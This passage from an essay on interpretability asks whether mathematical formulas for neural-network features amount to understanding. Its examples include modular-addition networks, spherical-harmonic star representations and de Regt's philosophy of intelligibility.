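The account is incomplete as a mechanism because it describes points and turns but not which parts of the network do the turning. The clock formula also fitted the scores of Yip and colleagues' pizza network, even though attention in that network does no multiplication.

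### Numerical integration

Yip and colleagues describe the step that the rotation account leaves out. In their account, the neurons have directions spread around the circle, and each one favours answers at twice its own angle when the midpoint lies on its side.

It also shows why the angle doubles. The active neurons lie on both sides of the midpoint's direction, and those nearest to it are the most active, so their outputs are centered on twice that angle. Only the factor of ⅔ requires computing the integral.

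The account can also be used to predict the effect of removing a neuron. In the example of 9 + 5 with eight neurons, the neuron at 225 degrees is nearest to the midpoint. Without it, the other three active neurons give their highest score to 11 o'clock instead of 2. A trained network has more neurons, so losing one would do less harm, but it would still mainly affect sums whose midpoints lie near that neuron's direction.

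Whether this account is simple depends on the measure. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes the number of things an explanation assumes, its length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and notes that these measures can rank explanations differently. The rotation account needs a few circles, while the integration account involves every neuron but covers them all with one rule. The trained directions are only roughly even, so an accurate version has to list them.

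The short version also doesn't explain why the actual error was far smaller than the bound Yip and colleagues could prove. Someone who has followed the whole account still doesn't know why the gaps and overlaps cancel so well.

Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms, and that no single level is the true one. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. In a pizza network, one could similarly treat "find the point for the sum" as one step, and use numerical integration to explain how the neurons carry it out. The two accounts are then compatible unless the higher-level one also claims that the network multiplies the waves directly.

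### Spherical harmonics of degree 3

Storan and colleagues' account of how language models represent stars includes seven functions of degree 3. If z is a star's height above the celestial equator on a sphere of radius 1, one of them, leaving out a constant factor, is

z·(5z² − 3)

This function divides the sky into four bands. It is positive around the north celestial pole, negative from about 51 degrees north to the equator, positive from there to 51 degrees south, and negative around the south celestial pole. Its value is 2.0 at Polaris, 0.74 at Sirius and −0.38 at Betelgeuse. No everyday idea groups Polaris with Sirius and separates both from Betelgeuse.

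The formula is still a good compression, because a star's two angles determine its value for all seven functions. The 188 objects in the data have 376 angles, which any star catalogue lists, and these generate 1,316 values. The same formulas also apply to stars outside the data. But even in the models with this pattern, the angle between two objects explained only about half of the variance in their similarity.

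It is hard to see consequences from the individual functions, and there is no reason to study one on its own, since turning the axes mixes all seven. Their combined effect is easier to follow. The degree-3 part of the similarity between two stars separated by an angle γ is

(5cos³γ − 3cos γ)/2

For stars 30 degrees apart, this is 0.32, compared with 0.63 for degree 2 and 0.87 for degree 1, so higher degrees help tell nearby stars apart.

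The account does not meet the causal criterion. Storan and colleagues' theory explains why the pattern should appear in the statistics of text, but it does not identify which parts of a model build or read the pattern.

### What training changes

Chemists would find the degree-3 functions less strange, because they know them as the shapes of f orbitals, which describe where certain electrons in an atom are likely to be. Many chemists can picture the lobes and say where a function changes sign. The formula is the same for everyone, so how strange it seems depends on the reader's skills.

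According to a review of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists' skills determine which qualities make a theory intelligible to them, and these qualities have varied through the history of physics. Lawler likewise notes that scientific communities differ on whether they need to be able to picture a theory.

For example, someone without musical training has to work out from the angles which chords in Storan and colleagues' study are neighbours, while a musician recognises the circle of fifths.

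Restating a description can also make it easier to understand. Chughtai and colleagues' account of networks that combine reorderings of objects requires readers to know about matrices and their traces. Wu and colleagues describe some of the same weights as corners of a tetrahedron that move onto one another, which more people can follow.

People may be able to understand a feature even if its formula means nothing to most readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the search for causal explanations of how networks work, would be intractable without it. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether networks trained on complex tasks are beyond human understanding.

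### Formulas and familiar words

Physics shows that someone who knows only a formula can understand what it describes, rather than just manipulate symbols. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, De Regt examines the change from classical to quantum physics and concludes that picturing a theory in space and time helps people understand it but isn't necessary. If physicists can understand a theory they cannot picture, people can also understand cos(2πn/5) without an English word for it.

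The comparison with physics has limits. Physicists spend years solving problems with the same few equations, which apply everywhere. People get far less practice with a formula for one network's features, and a second training run may produce different frequencies. But the general form recurs, so someone who has learned how waves add up can use that knowledge on many networks.

Exactness isn't necessary for understanding. De Regt points out in *Scientific understanding* that scientists often gain understanding from highly unrealistic models. Gromov's handwritten network differs from Nanda and colleagues' transformer because it uses every frequency and squares its inputs, but it shows more clearly why the output phase has to equal the sum of the input phases. Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in his definition of understanding, though he treats it as open to revision.

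Familiar descriptions carry the opposite risk, because they can make people feel that they understand when they don't. One question in the review of de Regt's book is whether his criteria exclude just-so stories, which can fit the evidence and be easy to follow. A geometric picture can also mislead in this way. The circle of months suggests that a model adds months by moving around the circle, but experiments by Feucht and colleagues indicate that Llama 3.1 8B does not.

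*Evaluating Explanations* recommends explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that no small change improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. The phase rule is hard to vary because the neuron's wave no longer peaks at the right answer if the phases are related in any other way. The helix of numbers is easier to vary because it did almost as well without its linear component in Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions.

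A formula may also describe what a network computes without explaining what the feature is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use David Marr's three levels for analysing any system that processes information. From lowest to highest, these are: the physical implementation, the algorithm and its representations, and the goal and why the strategy suits it. The highest level is easy for modular addition because the researchers chose the task.

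We often don't know the purpose of a feature in a language model, even when we have an exact formula for it. A wave of period 10 over the numbers could help the model with the last digit in addition. It could also reflect how often people write round numbers, since Fu and colleagues found the same periodic pattern in simple word counts. The formula is the same in both cases. The high-low frequency detectors probably help find the boundaries of objects, and that purpose is easier to explain than their formula.

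Williams and colleagues separate two easily confused senses of "feature". The vehicle is the pattern inside the network, such as a circle of activations, and the content is what the pattern represents, such as the month. A formula for a circle describes the vehicle, so the reader still has to learn the content from labelled inputs and what the network does with it from interventions.

They also argue that people should judge a description by how well it serves a particular aim, such as predicting how a network generalises or controlling its output. On that view, there may be no single answer to whether a formula amounts to understanding. For example, the rotation account is good for predicting which answers compete, while the integration account is better for predicting which sums will fail if a neuron is damaged.

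### Testing what a reader can do

These differences can be tested, because each criterion implies something that a person who understands should be able to do. The tests researchers run on their formulas mostly measure how well the formulas fit the network, not what a person can do with them. Automatic labelling can test whether a label lets a reader predict a feature's activation, but that reader is usually a language model.

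Some researchers have used the descriptions they found in ways that suggest understanding. Gurnee and colleagues used their account of character counting to predict that inserting "@@" would disrupt a line break, and Gromov could write working weights from a formula. But these researchers are experts who had studied the networks closely, so their success shows little about what an ordinary reader would gain from the same descriptions.

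A direct experiment could give one group of people an English label for a feature, another a formula and a third the raw weights, with equal instruction for all three. Each group would then predict the feature's value for new inputs, identify the closest wrong answers, and say what happens when one part is removed.

The most useful question would be about a network that no group had seen, such as another of Nanda and colleagues' networks, which used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31. Someone who understood the rotation account could work out that network's scores, but someone who had only memorised the table for 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 could not.
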